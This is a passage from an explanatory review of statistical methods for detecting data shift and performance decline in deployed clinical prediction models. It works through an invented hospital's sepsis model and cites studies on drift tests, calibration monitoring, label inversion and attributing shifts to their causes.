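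Another approach trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than guessing on records it has not seen, the data have changed. In the invented hospital, the classifier could simply call a record new if creatinine is missing and old if it is present. This rule is right for 80% of old records and 60% of new ones, or 70% overall if there are equal numbers of both. On 500 held-out records, it would get about 350 right, while guessing would get about 250, with a standard deviation of 11. To search for the cause of the change, people can look at the records that the classifier most confidently calls new.

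A third option is to test only the model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues use this method, which they call black box shift detection. It needs no access to the model's workings and reduces many inputs to the scores that clinicians see. For example, a crude sepsis model might consider only whether a patient has a creatinine result, and give a risk of 4.5% to those who do and 2% to those who do not. Before the laboratory change, its predictions for a week add up to 400 × 0.045 + 100 × 0.02 = 20 cases. Afterwards, they add up to 200 × 0.045 + 300 × 0.02 = 15. The average score falls from 4% to 3%, and the hospital can see this before it has any outcome labels.

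However, the average score alone is not enough to detect change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs that shift at once, one raising scores and the other lowering them, so the average stays almost the same. Comparing the full distribution of scores helps, but the inputs can also change without altering that distribution.

### What to compare with, and for how long

The results of all these tests depend on the reference window, the period that supplies the old data. With a fixed reference, such as the training data, small changes accumulate until they are visible, but every winter may look like a shift. A rolling reference, such as the previous month, adapts to the seasons but also to faults. Once the invented hospital's reference month contains only data from the new laboratory system, 60% of creatinine values are missing in both windows, so the PSI returns to 0 even though the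 fault remains. Comparing each month with the same month of the previous year accounts for the seasons but requires a long history.

The length of the recent window determines the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm. Suppose the invented hospital looks at the past two weeks, as Mayo did. On the first day after the laboratory change, 13 of the 14 days are still normal, and only 23% of the patients in the window lack a result. The PSI passes 0.25 only on the eighth day. A one-day window would show the full jump at once, but small changes would be hard to detect because daily figures vary so much by chance.

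### Two hundred tests a day

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If a model has 200 features and software tests each one every day, the hospital can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading the alarms. Mayo's page coloured a feature red at the same 5% level, so about six of its 126 features would have been red even if nothing at the hospital had changed.

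The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 200 features, a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The hospital can expect about one false alarm every 20 days instead of ten a day, but small changes take much longer to detect.

A sequential test avoids much of this delay because it adds up evidence from day to day instead of starting again each morning. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a common one. If z is today's deviation from the reference average, in standard deviations of the normal daily variation, the running total is

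S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − 0.5)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. On a normal day z is around 0, so the total tends to fall back to 0. A persistent deviation of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 a day. A second total tracks deviations in the other direction.

The table compares the three rules for 200 inputs whose daily values are independent and roughly normally distributed. The small shift might be a rise in patients' average pulse of one standard deviation of its daily variation. The CUSUM rule uses a threshold of 10, and its false alarm rate comes from a standard approximation.

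| Rule for each input | False alarms if nothing changes | Average delay for a small shift | When missing creatinine at 60% sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 10 a day | 6 days | First day |
| Daily test with Bonferroni correction | 1 in 20 days | About 260 days | First day |
| CUSUM | About 1 a year | About 20 days | Second day |

The correction does not hinder detection when a whole code disappears, because that change is more than eight standard deviations. For gradual faults, such as the troponin fault at Mayo, it makes a daily test almost useless, and CUSUM is clearly better. All three rules would perform worse on real hospital data, which vary by day of the week and in which one unusual day often follows another.

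Methods of this kind come from factories, where engineers call them statistical process control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies them to medical images in a simulation of 100 images a day for 60 days. The methods detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a switch from one hospital's collection to another's. Both changes are large, so the simulation provides little evidence of how soon the methods would detect a gradual change.

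### Trials on images and emergency calls

Rabanser and colleagues carried out an early systematic comparison of these tests, using small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They altered the pictures in various ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some of one kind, and recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% level:

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
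|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on compressed images | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The tests on the model's outputs did best overall, even with a Bonferroni correction, but their detection rates varied widely between alterations. With 100 images, they detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. Removing some of the images of one digit, which resembles a disease becoming rarer, was among the hardest changes to detect. The tests detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. A small hospital may not see 10,000 patients in a year, so it could not rely on these tests for subtle shifts. The study is several years old and did not use medical data.

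In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their model identified 14 findings, such as pneumonia. An MMD test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 and the end of the first wave, both after a delay. The model's AUROC hardly changed, which the team takes as evidence that measuring performance is a poor way to detect data shift.

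That conclusion is true but less alarming than it sounds, because a performance measure should stay steady if the model still works. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The stable AUROC therefore shows only that the model still recognised the old findings about as well as before. The team did not correct its p-values for repeated testing, so some may have fallen below 5% by chance.

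The results on sample size are more useful to a hospital. Kore and colleagues added men to the new data until they made up an extra 50% of it. With 500 images in each window, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 when the extra share reached 40%. A large radiology department may collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. The tests also detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The team could not explain the difference.

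For slower changes, it helps to see all the periods at once. The dashi library by Fernández-Narro and colleagues measures the difference between every pair of months with the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compare distributions P and Q, it first takes their average, M = (P + Q) / 2, and then calculates

distance = √(½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p · log₂(p / m), where p and m are a group's shares in the two distributions. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For missing creatinine, it is 0.35. Unlike the PSI, the distance stays finite when a group is empty in one period, which happens whenever a new code appears. The library then draws each month as a point on a map, with similar months close together. A sudden change appears as a gap between clusters, and seasons as a repeating pattern.

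The team applied it to the notes from 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, from 2014 to 2025. The map has a sharp break at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its storage system. Models trained only on data from before the break did worst in later years, so in this case the shift in the data coincided with a loss of accuracy. The team has not yet identified the source of another break, in March 2020. All its models performed unusually well on the calls from 2020, probably because lockdown had reduced the variety of emergencies.

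### The case for formal tests

At Mayo, people decided which shifts mattered. Faust admits that one analyst may see a 5% shift in a feature as trivial while another wants immediate action, and the team settled such cases by email. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues want to replace this kind of judgement with tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator, had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

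Their proposal separates two questions that people often run together. A test for data shift takes as its null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until there is evidence against it, that the old and new distributions are the same. A test for performance assumes that the model's performance has fallen by no more than a margin τ, which clinicians choose in advance:

- Data shift: H₀: P_old = P_new
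- Performance: H₀: M_old − M_new ≤ τ

M is a performance measure such as accuracy, so the performance test needs outcome labels. If the data test raises an alarm, the hospital runs the performance test, and if performance has fallen, it looks for the patients who are affected. For monitoring many inputs at once, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as SAFFRON, which limit the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are false) as new tests keep arriving.

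The separation is an improvement, and an agreed error rate is easier to audit than an email discussion. But unlike the performance test, the data test has no margin, so with enough patients it will reject stability over differences too small to matter, as the KS test did with the bank's customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to test instead whether a change exceeds a tolerance set by the user. That seems better suited to a hospital, whose patients are never exactly the same from one month to the next.

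The stated error rates also depend on Dolin and colleagues' assumption that records within each period are independent, which hospital data violate. Control Tower made 80,000 predictions a day for the inpatients of two hospitals, so many of them must have concerned the same patients. A test that treated them as 80,000 separate people would raise far more false alarms than the stated 5%. Dolin and colleagues reject a rival approach, conformal prediction, partly because hospital data violate its assumptions in the same way, and they leave dependence over time to future work. A hospital can reduce the problem by testing one record per patient, but this makes the sample smaller.

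### Harmless alarms and undetected harm

The main objection to all these methods is that a shift in the inputs is not the same as a loss of accuracy, and many detected shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The tests easily detected the change, but the model was as accurate as before. They even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which came from slightly different ways of writing a 6 and did not matter. In Valencia, the models did better in 2020 than in other years. Clalit's monitoring detected a new test kit that apparently had little effect on its scores.

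Other detected shifts do coincide with worse model performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that uses chest X-rays to check the position of feeding tubes. A test that combined a classifier with a KS test raised an alarm when the images came from another manufacturer's equipment, and the model's AUROC also fell. None of these studies followed a series of real alarms at a hospital and counted how many coincided with worse predictions, so we don't know how often an alarm deserves a response. This matters more if software acts on alarms without human approval, as in the work by Subasri and colleagues on updates triggered by drift.

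Hospitals can avoid some alarms about harmless shifts by giving more weight to the features that matter most to the model, as Mayo did, or by monitoring the model's scores as well as its inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the records that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking whether the model is still accurate on them. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with far fewer labels than a full evaluation would need, but it requires someone who can supply the correct labels.

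The more serious half of the objection is that harm can go undetected. In the earlier example of label shift, the sepsis rate doubles to 8% in a bad winter. If 60% of septic patients and 10% of others have low blood pressure, the share of all patients with low blood pressure rises only from 12% to 14%. The PSI is 0.004, about a seventieth of the usual cut-off and half of what chance can produce in a week's 500 patients. A test on this input would probably miss the change that week, even though the model now underestimates every patient's risk. Other inputs would add some evidence, as would more weeks of data, but by then the winter might be over.

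Waiting for more input data does not help detect a pure concept shift. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of sepsis for patients with given inputs, while the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. The PSI, the KS statistic, the MMD and the classifier all use only x, and so do tests on the model's outputs, because the scores are calculated from x. None of them can raise an alarm more often than it would by chance. Improving the tests cannot change this, because the inputs contain no information about the shift.

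The checks are still worth running because most real changes leave some trace in the inputs. They take little effort and are particularly good at catching broken feeds and lost codes, which change a large part of the data at once. But they cannot replace outcome labels. Mayo's team had intended to collect these labels for Control Tower by recording which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Without them, the team could see that troponin results were disappearing from the model's inputs but could not directly measure whether the predictions had become less accurate.

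## Measuring performance when outcomes arrive late

Once outcome labels arrive, a hospital can compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. This can reveal changes that don't show up in the inputs, but the evidence builds up slowly. Doctors also act on the predictions, which alters the outcomes the hospital is measuring.

### How many patients a test needs

Suppose the sepsis rate at the invented hospital rises from 4% to 5% while the model's predictions stay the same. A standard formula gives the number of patients, n, that a test needs to detect a change from rate p₀ to rate p₁:

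n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80%. Here n is (0.384 + 0.183)² / 0.01², or about 3,200 patients. At 500 a week, that takes almost six and a half weeks. The formula assumes that the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 6,700 patients from each period.

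Large changes take far less time to detect. If a bad winter doubles the rate to 8%, outcomes from about 230 patients, or half a week's admissions, are enough to show it, although the earlier test on blood pressure would probably have missed it. By contrast, the count of missing creatinine results reveals the laboratory fault on the first day, but it takes outcomes from about 2,500 patients, or five weeks' admissions, to confirm that the crude model now predicts 15 cases a week when 20 occur.

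These times do not include the wait for the labels. The sepsis label that Boussina and colleagues used adds about a week. If the outcome rate for the VA's 90-day score changed on 1 January by as much as in the sepsis example, and the VA saw only 500 new patients a week, the test would not reach 80% power until mid-May. Using only the outcomes that have already arrived would exaggerate the death rate, because a death appears in the record within days, but nobody can count a patient as a 90-day survivor before day 90.

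Discrimination is even harder to track weekly. With 20 septic patients a week and a true AUROC of 0.80, the measured weekly value would range from about 0.68 to 0.92 by chance alone.

### Control charts for outcomes

The simplest control chart plots the number of septic patients each week, with limits three standard deviations above and below the average. For the invented hospital, the average is 20 and the limits are about 7 and 33. If the sepsis rate rises to 5%, the weekly average becomes 25, and the chart takes about five months on average to trigger an alarm. The chart compares each week with the limits separately, so a run of slightly high weeks does not trigger one.

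The CUSUM chart described earlier for inputs adds up such evidence. For outcomes, it also has to allow for the fact that some patients were at higher risk than others. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend a chart that other statisticians had designed for surgical results. Their chart compares two explanations of each outcome, that the predicted risk p was right and that the true risk was

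g = δ · p^γ / (δ · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here δ multiplies the odds of every prediction, and γ stretches or compresses the differences between patients. With both equal to 1, g is simply p. The user chooses in advance the values that would matter clinically. After each patient, the chart updates a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + W)

W is the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome was under g than under p. If y is 1 for sepsis and 0 for none, and γ = 1, it simplifies to

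W = y · ln δ − ln(1 − p + δp)

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, so δ = 2. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% adds 0.65 to the total if they develop sepsis and subtracts 0.04 if they don't. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% who develops sepsis adds only 0.51, because the outcome was less surprising. If every patient's predicted risk is 4% and the predictions are right, a week's patients lower the total by about 6 on average, so it stays near 0. If the odds have doubled, the total rises by about 7 a week on average.

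If the sepsis rate rises only to 5%, a typical week still lowers this chart's total by 2, and the chart may not give an alarm for a very long time. A hospital that wants to detect this smaller rise needs a second chart with δ of about 1.26.

Franck and colleagues set the alarm limit by assuming that the predictions are correct, drawing thousands of sets of random outcomes from them, and seeing how high the total climbs by chance. They tested the chart in simulations with a false alarm risk of 1 in 200 at each time point. With correct predictions, false alarms came after 205 to 234 time points on average. Once the simulated predictions had lost calibration, the alarm came after 14 to 43 time points.

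A hospital should not expect alarms that quickly. The simulated risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of the cases had the outcome. At a sepsis rate of 4%, each patient supplies only about a third as much evidence of a doubling in the odds as in the simulation. With one patient per time point, the invented hospital would also get a false alarm twice a week, because it admits 200 patients in less than three days. A stricter limit would prevent this but would also delay real alarms.

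Franck and colleagues used a much stricter limit, 1 in 100,000, to monitor a model that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small photographs. They had trained it without pictures of birds or aeroplanes. The chart stayed below its limit for 8,000 pictures and gave an alarm after 47 pictures of the missing kinds. The correct answer was available immediately for every picture, which a hospital can't arrange.

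### Following the calibration curve

An alarm does not show how the predictions are wrong. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of models for surgical patients, describes two summary measures that help. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The calibration slope, which corresponds to γ in the formula above, measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, for example close to 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome.

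A calibration curve shows more detail by plotting the observed rate against the predicted risk. This is particularly useful for clinical models because calibration can decline while the AUROC stays steady, as Davis found in VA hospitals. But a curve drawn from all past patients changes too slowly, and one drawn from last week's patients is mostly noise.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, deal with this by adjusting the curve after every patient. Their method, online stochastic gradient descent, moves the curve a small step in the direction that would have fitted the latest outcome better. The gap between a patient's predicted risk and the current curve is a measure of miscalibration. A detector with an adaptive window then monitors these gaps:

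1. It adds the latest gap to a window of recent ones.
2. It tries dividing the window into an older and a newer part at different places.
3. If the average gap differs between the parts by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part.
4. If the newer gaps are larger, it reports calibration drift.

The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the detector sensitive to small shifts. After a change, the window shrinks to the recent patients seen since then. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) points out that engineers can use these patients to update the model.

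Davis and colleagues report that the system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. They present it as suitable for many kinds of models, which seems right because a calibration curve requires only predictions and outcomes. Franck and colleagues, however, describe it as limited to logistic regression.

A fixed window is easier to set up. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked models of COVID-19 survival in New York on the latest 2,000 patients, moving the window forward by 500 patients at a time. Miscalibration above a threshold triggered an update, and the updated models outperformed the originals in every wave of the pandemic. At the invented hospital, such a window would cover four weeks and move once a week, so it would be slow to show a sudden change.

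### Patients whom the average hides

Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can conceal a decline in one group of patients. Suppose that 50 of the invented hospital's 500 weekly admissions are kidney patients, and that their sepsis rate doubles from 4% to 8% while everyone else's stays the same. The hospital's overall rate rises only to 4.4%. The sample size formula shows what this does to detection:

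| Data tested | Change in sepsis rate | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 4% to 5% | 3,200 | 6.4 weeks |
| Kidney patients only | 4% to 5% | 3,200 | 64 weeks |
| Kidney patients only | 4% to 8% | 230 | 5 weeks |
| All patients, when only the kidney patients' rate doubles | 4% to 4.4% | 19,400 | 39 weeks |

Testing the group separately would therefore reveal the doubling about eight months sooner, but the hospital doesn't know beforehand which group to test. Each time it tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it can expect one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of these, but detecting the change among the kidney patients would then take more than eight weeks instead of five. A smaller decline in a small group may go undetected for over a year whatever the method. Dolin and colleagues list the search for the worst-affected groups as an unsolved problem.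 Their framework reserves a separate set of clinical variables for this search, which the model need not use.

### When a useful model looks wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that predictions don't affect outcomes. But a hospital installs a sepsis model so that doctors will treat patients earlier, and successful treatment changes the label. Suppose the invented model has the sensitivity and positive predictive value reported for COMPOSER, so that 16 of its 80 weekly alerts are for patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 4 of those 16, the records will contain only 12 true alerts. The positive predictive value will appear to fall from 20% to 15%, and the sensitivity from 80% to 75%. The model will also appear to overestimate risk, since it predicted 20 cases and only 16 occurred. If treatment prevented sepsis in all 16, every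 alert would look false in the records.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this change in the record a label inversion. They note that label inversion does not affect models that only diagnose a patient's present condition, because treatment cannot change whether a bone was broken when the X-ray was taken. Their simulations used records of 130,000 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Mount Sinai in New York.

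In a simulation published in 2023, researchers tested a model that predicted death after admission to intensive care. They divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one and "deployed" it in the next. In 5% of the cases in which it correctly predicted death, they changed the outcome to survival, as if the alert had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model retrained on unaltered records. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the published range for this loss of specificity as 9% to 39%.

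The effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, partly because the simulation also changed 1% of correctly unflagged survivors into deaths. These deaths represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had not flagged them. If 100 of every 1,000 patients die, the alerts save four or five people and neglect kills four, so about half of the altered outcomes may represent harm from the model rather than benefit. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but the figures above include neglect. They also depend on the hospital retraining without adjusting for the alerts.

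A model can also distort the data used to train another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney injury model whose alerts also prevented some later deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. When alerts prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the new model's training data. The new model's AUROC was 0.83 instead of 0.86, and its specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. This loss is smaller, but it could be harder to trace because the new model's developers may not know about the older one.

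### When a false alarm confirms itself

Alerts can also cause the outcome they predict. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death, so doctors give palliative care instead of treatment and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the record, and a retrained model learns from it.

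The team simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. The initial model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. Whenever doctors trusted a false alarm, the simulation changed the patient's label to death, and the team then updated the model on these altered records. When doctors trusted every alarm, the share of survivors wrongly flagged rose with each update, even though the team reset the threshold each time to hold it at 20%. The AUROC of a logistic regression model stayed stable, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. A random forest that the team never updated did better than one updated on the altered records. The decline was slower when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

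Adam and colleagues call this a worst case, and the arithmetic supports that description. Of 100 patients, 90 would otherwise survive, and the first model would flag 18 of those 90. If all 18 died, the death rate would rise from 10% to 28%, which no hospital would overlook.

The same mechanism is more plausible for labels that depend on doctors' decisions. For example, an alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics for a patient who has no infection. Those orders meet the first half of COMPOSER's definition of sepsis. If the patient's organ failure score then rises for another reason, the case is recorded as a correct prediction of sepsis, although the alert caused no death. Adam and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in sensitivity after a model goes live to detect this effect. But prevented cases lower the apparent sensitivity, so the two effects can cancel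 out, and steady sensitivity doesn't rule out either one.

### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies depend on knowing which patients the model affected. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that hospitals promptly start tracking those patients. Software can easily record who received an alert, but it is harder to record whether the alert changed a patient's care, because the doctor might have given antibiotics anyway and asking about every alert adds work. Vaid and colleagues concede that proper tracking would require hospitals to stop using a model until they had a better way to deliver its predictions.

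With such a record, analysts could leave out the affected patients. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every flagged patient from the new data worked best among the practical methods. But at the invented hospital, this would remove 80 patients a week, including 16 of the 20 with sepsis. The sepsis rate among the rest would be about 1%, and analysts could not use their data to measure how often alerts are right. Analysts could instead add a model input that indicates which patients had earlier alerts. Vaid and colleagues found that retrained models relied too heavily on this input and did worse on new patients.

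Withholding some alerts at random gives cleaner evidence because it shows what happens to patients when doctors do not see the prediction. Suppose the invented hospital withholds one alert in ten, or eight a week. It would need about 250 withheld alerts to estimate the positive predictive value to within five percentage points, which would take 31 weeks. About 50 of those patients would develop sepsis without their doctors receiving an alert. This is hard to defend if the hospital already believes that the alerts save lives, but easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help. Adam and colleagues also raise the practical objection that doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently.

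Causal adjustment is meant to provide the same information without withholding anything. Analysts estimate e, the probability that a patient with a given record receives the treatment, and use the outcomes of untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to the treated ones without treatment. Each untreated patient counts as 1 / (1 − e) patients. The method reveals less about a model the more closely doctors follow it, because fewer flagged patients go untreated. If doctors treat 72 of 80 flagged patients and e is 0.9 for each, the other 8 each count as ten, and one extra case of sepsis among them changes the estimated positive predictive value by 12.5 percentage points.

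The adjustment also assumes that the record contains every reason for treating one patient and not another. If doctors withheld antibiotics from those eight because they looked well, and nobody recorded how they looked, the estimate will be too low. Comparing predictions with outcomes only among untreated patients with similar records avoids the large weights, but it depends on the same assumption.

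The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends target trial emulation, a more ambitious kind of causal analysis. Researchers write the plan for an imaginary randomized trial, including who is eligible, what an alert leads doctors to do and when follow-up begins, then imitate that trial as closely as possible with existing records. This estimates whether acting on alerts improves patients' outcomes, which matters more to a hospital than whether the predictions look accurate. It would not give early warning of drift, because it needs data from a long period in which the alerts worked the same way.

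### Substitute labels

Hospitals can shorten the wait by using a substitute for the true label that is available sooner, such as an early antibiotic order or a diagnosis that software extracts from doctors' notes. Kore and colleagues used software in this way with radiologists' reports. Language models can now process such notes in bulk, but their mistakes carry over into the performance measurements.

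Suppose software finds 90% of true sepsis cases in the notes and wrongly labels 2% of the other patients as septic. If the true rate is 4%, the software will report 5.5%, and more than a third of the cases it labels will be false. If these errors are unrelated to the monitored model's scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to be 0.69. These errors would be tolerable for monitoring if their rates stayed constant, since a real change would still show. But if a new note template raises the share of wrongly labelled patients from 2% to 3%, the reported sepsis rate will rise to 6.5%. A real increase in sepsis from 4% to 5% would produce almost the same figure (6.4%), so the labelling software needs to be monitored too.

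Substitute labels can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may write "possible sepsis" in the notes, and the software may count the patient as a case. People can check for this by reading a random sample of charts, including those of patients without alerts. Dolin and colleagues suggest research on active labelling, in which software chooses the most informative cases for people to label. This saves effort, but the selected cases are not typical, so analysts must correct for how they were chosen.

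### Estimates without any labels

Some methods estimate performance from the model's scores alone. If a week's 80 alerts have well-calibrated scores that add up to 16, about 16 of the alerts should be right, giving a positive predictive value of 20%. This works under covariate shift if the model learned the risks correctly. Dolin and colleagues note that the underlying assumption that P(y | x) has not changed usually can't be verified without a separate test. After the laboratory fault, for example, the same method would predict 15 cases of sepsis a week, because it uses the faulty scores as if they were correct.

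Another method assumes label shift and estimates the new outcome rate from the number of alerts. The invented model flags 80% of septic patients and 13.3% of the others. If the sepsis rate doubles to 8%, weekly alerts should rise from 80 to about 93, and an analyst who sees 93 alerts can infer the 8% rate. But a virus that causes fever without bacterial sepsis could add 13 false alerts a week and produce the same total. The analyst would then wrongly report that the sepsis rate had doubled. COVID-19 may have created this situation at the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, and only a review of the patients' charts could have shown whether it did.

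## Finding the cause and choosing a response

When weekly alerts at the invented hospital rise from 80 to 93, the right response depends on the cause. If sepsis has doubled, the model should raise every patient's risk estimate, but if a virus is causing fevers, higher estimates would only produce more false alerts. A doctor could find the cause by reading the 93 patients' charts. About 32 true sepsis cases would confirm that the sepsis rate has doubled, while about 16 would point to the virus.

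### Tracing an alarm to its source

Many alarms don't need a doctor at first, because an engineer can check the data feed in an afternoon. For example, when missing creatinine results trigger an alarm, the engineer counts the week's results at each step between the laboratory and the model. The laboratory system sent 400 and the chart displays 400, but the model's feature table contains only 200. The results are being lost where software turns messages into features, and the 200 lost messages carry the code 14682-9. If doctors had ordered fewer tests, the laboratory's count would have fallen too.

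A real change in the patients shows up at every step, usually in several inputs at once. For example, a new ward for very old patients raises the average age and shifts kidney function and blood pressure, and the admissions office can explain the change.

If the feed is working correctly, outcome labels can help distinguish label shift from concept shift. In label shift, the odds of sepsis rise by the same factor for everyone. After the winter doubling, about 34% of patients with a score of 20% should develop sepsis, and about 68% of those with a score of 50%. If the risk has risen only for patients with a fever, the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed, which is concept shift, and applying the same correction to every patient will not fix the model.

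Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a different order, in which staff first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients or in how the hospital measures them, and finally review how the hospital assigns outcome labels. The working group presents this as a way to rank likely causes and doesn't claim that it proves any of them. The order suits a gradual decline, but after the creatinine fault the first step would take five weeks of outcomes, while an engineer could find the unread code on the first day.

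### Software that identifies the kind of shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, automate part of this search for medical images. Their method needs no outcome labels for the new patients:

1. Compare the new images with a reference set in two ways, using KS tests on the model's outputs and an MMD test on features of the images. Stop if neither finds a difference.
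2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common the disease now is, and resample the reference images to match.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the change to label shift, which the paper calls prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, covariate shift is present. If the outputs differed before the resampling but match after it, the disease rate has changed as well.

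Suppose 10% of the reference X-rays show pneumonia and the method estimates 20% in the new ones. It then draws a new reference set in which 20% show pneumonia. If the new X-rays look like that set, the increase in pneumonia explains the alarm. If they still look different, a new scanner or a different group of patients may be responsible.

The image features come from a self-supervised encoder, a neural network that learns to summarise images as lists of numbers without using any diagnoses. Tests on these features can detect many changes that tests on the model's outputs miss. With 250 mammography exams, the output tests detected 25% of scanner changes, while all but one of the feature tests detected at least 80%; the exception used an untrained network. The output tests were better at detecting changes in the disease rate. A hospital that relied on output tests alone could overlook a new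 scanner, even though Rabanser and colleagues had found these tests best overall.

The method correctly identified 85% of changes in the disease rate with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified an average of 89% of scanner changes with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. When both changed together, it identified the combination 85% of the time with 1,000 images, though less often in some collections.

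These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing collections, so every shift was one of the three kinds that the method can identify, which do not include concept shift. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients without other information, such as the scanner's name or the patients' ages.

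Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for the wrong kind of shift can severely damage a model, as the lost creatinine results illustrate. Before the fault, 90% of septic patients and about 80% of the others had a result. Afterwards, only 40% of all patients appear to have one. No mix of the two groups could produce that figure, and the closest match is a hospital with no septic patients. Software that assumed label shift would therefore lower every patient's predicted risk to zero, while 20 patients a week continued to develop sepsis. Comparing the inputs after resampling, as in step 3, would reveal the mistake because they would still not match.

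*WATCH* (2025) describes a method that can recognise concept shift. The method runs one monitor on the inputs alone and a second on the relation between inputs and outcomes, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It diagnoses an extreme covariate shift if both monitors raise an alarm, and a concept shift if only the second does. This rule works when one thing changes at a time. The creatinine fault changes both the inputs and what a missing result implies, so both monitors could raise an alarm, and the method would report a covariate shift. An engineer might then look for new kinds of patients when the cause was a missing code.

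### Dividing a loss among several causes

Sometimes two changes happen at once. The invented model normally misses 4 of the 20 sepsis cases in a week. Suppose a feed fault alone would raise the misses to 6, and a bad winter alone would double both figures, to 8 missed cases out of 40. With both together, the model misses 12 of 40, which is 8 more than in a normal week. The hospital then has to decide how many of those 8 to attribute to the fault.

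Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, answer such questions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. An analyst calculates how much each cause adds in every order in which the causes could have occurred, then takes the average:

- Fault: ½ × [(6 − 4) + (12 − 8)] = 3
- Winter: ½ × [(8 − 4) + (12 − 6)] = 5

The shares add up to 8, as they should, but they don't reliably show how much a repair would help. If engineers fix the feed during the winter, missed cases fall from 12 to 8 a week, so the repair prevents 4, not 3.

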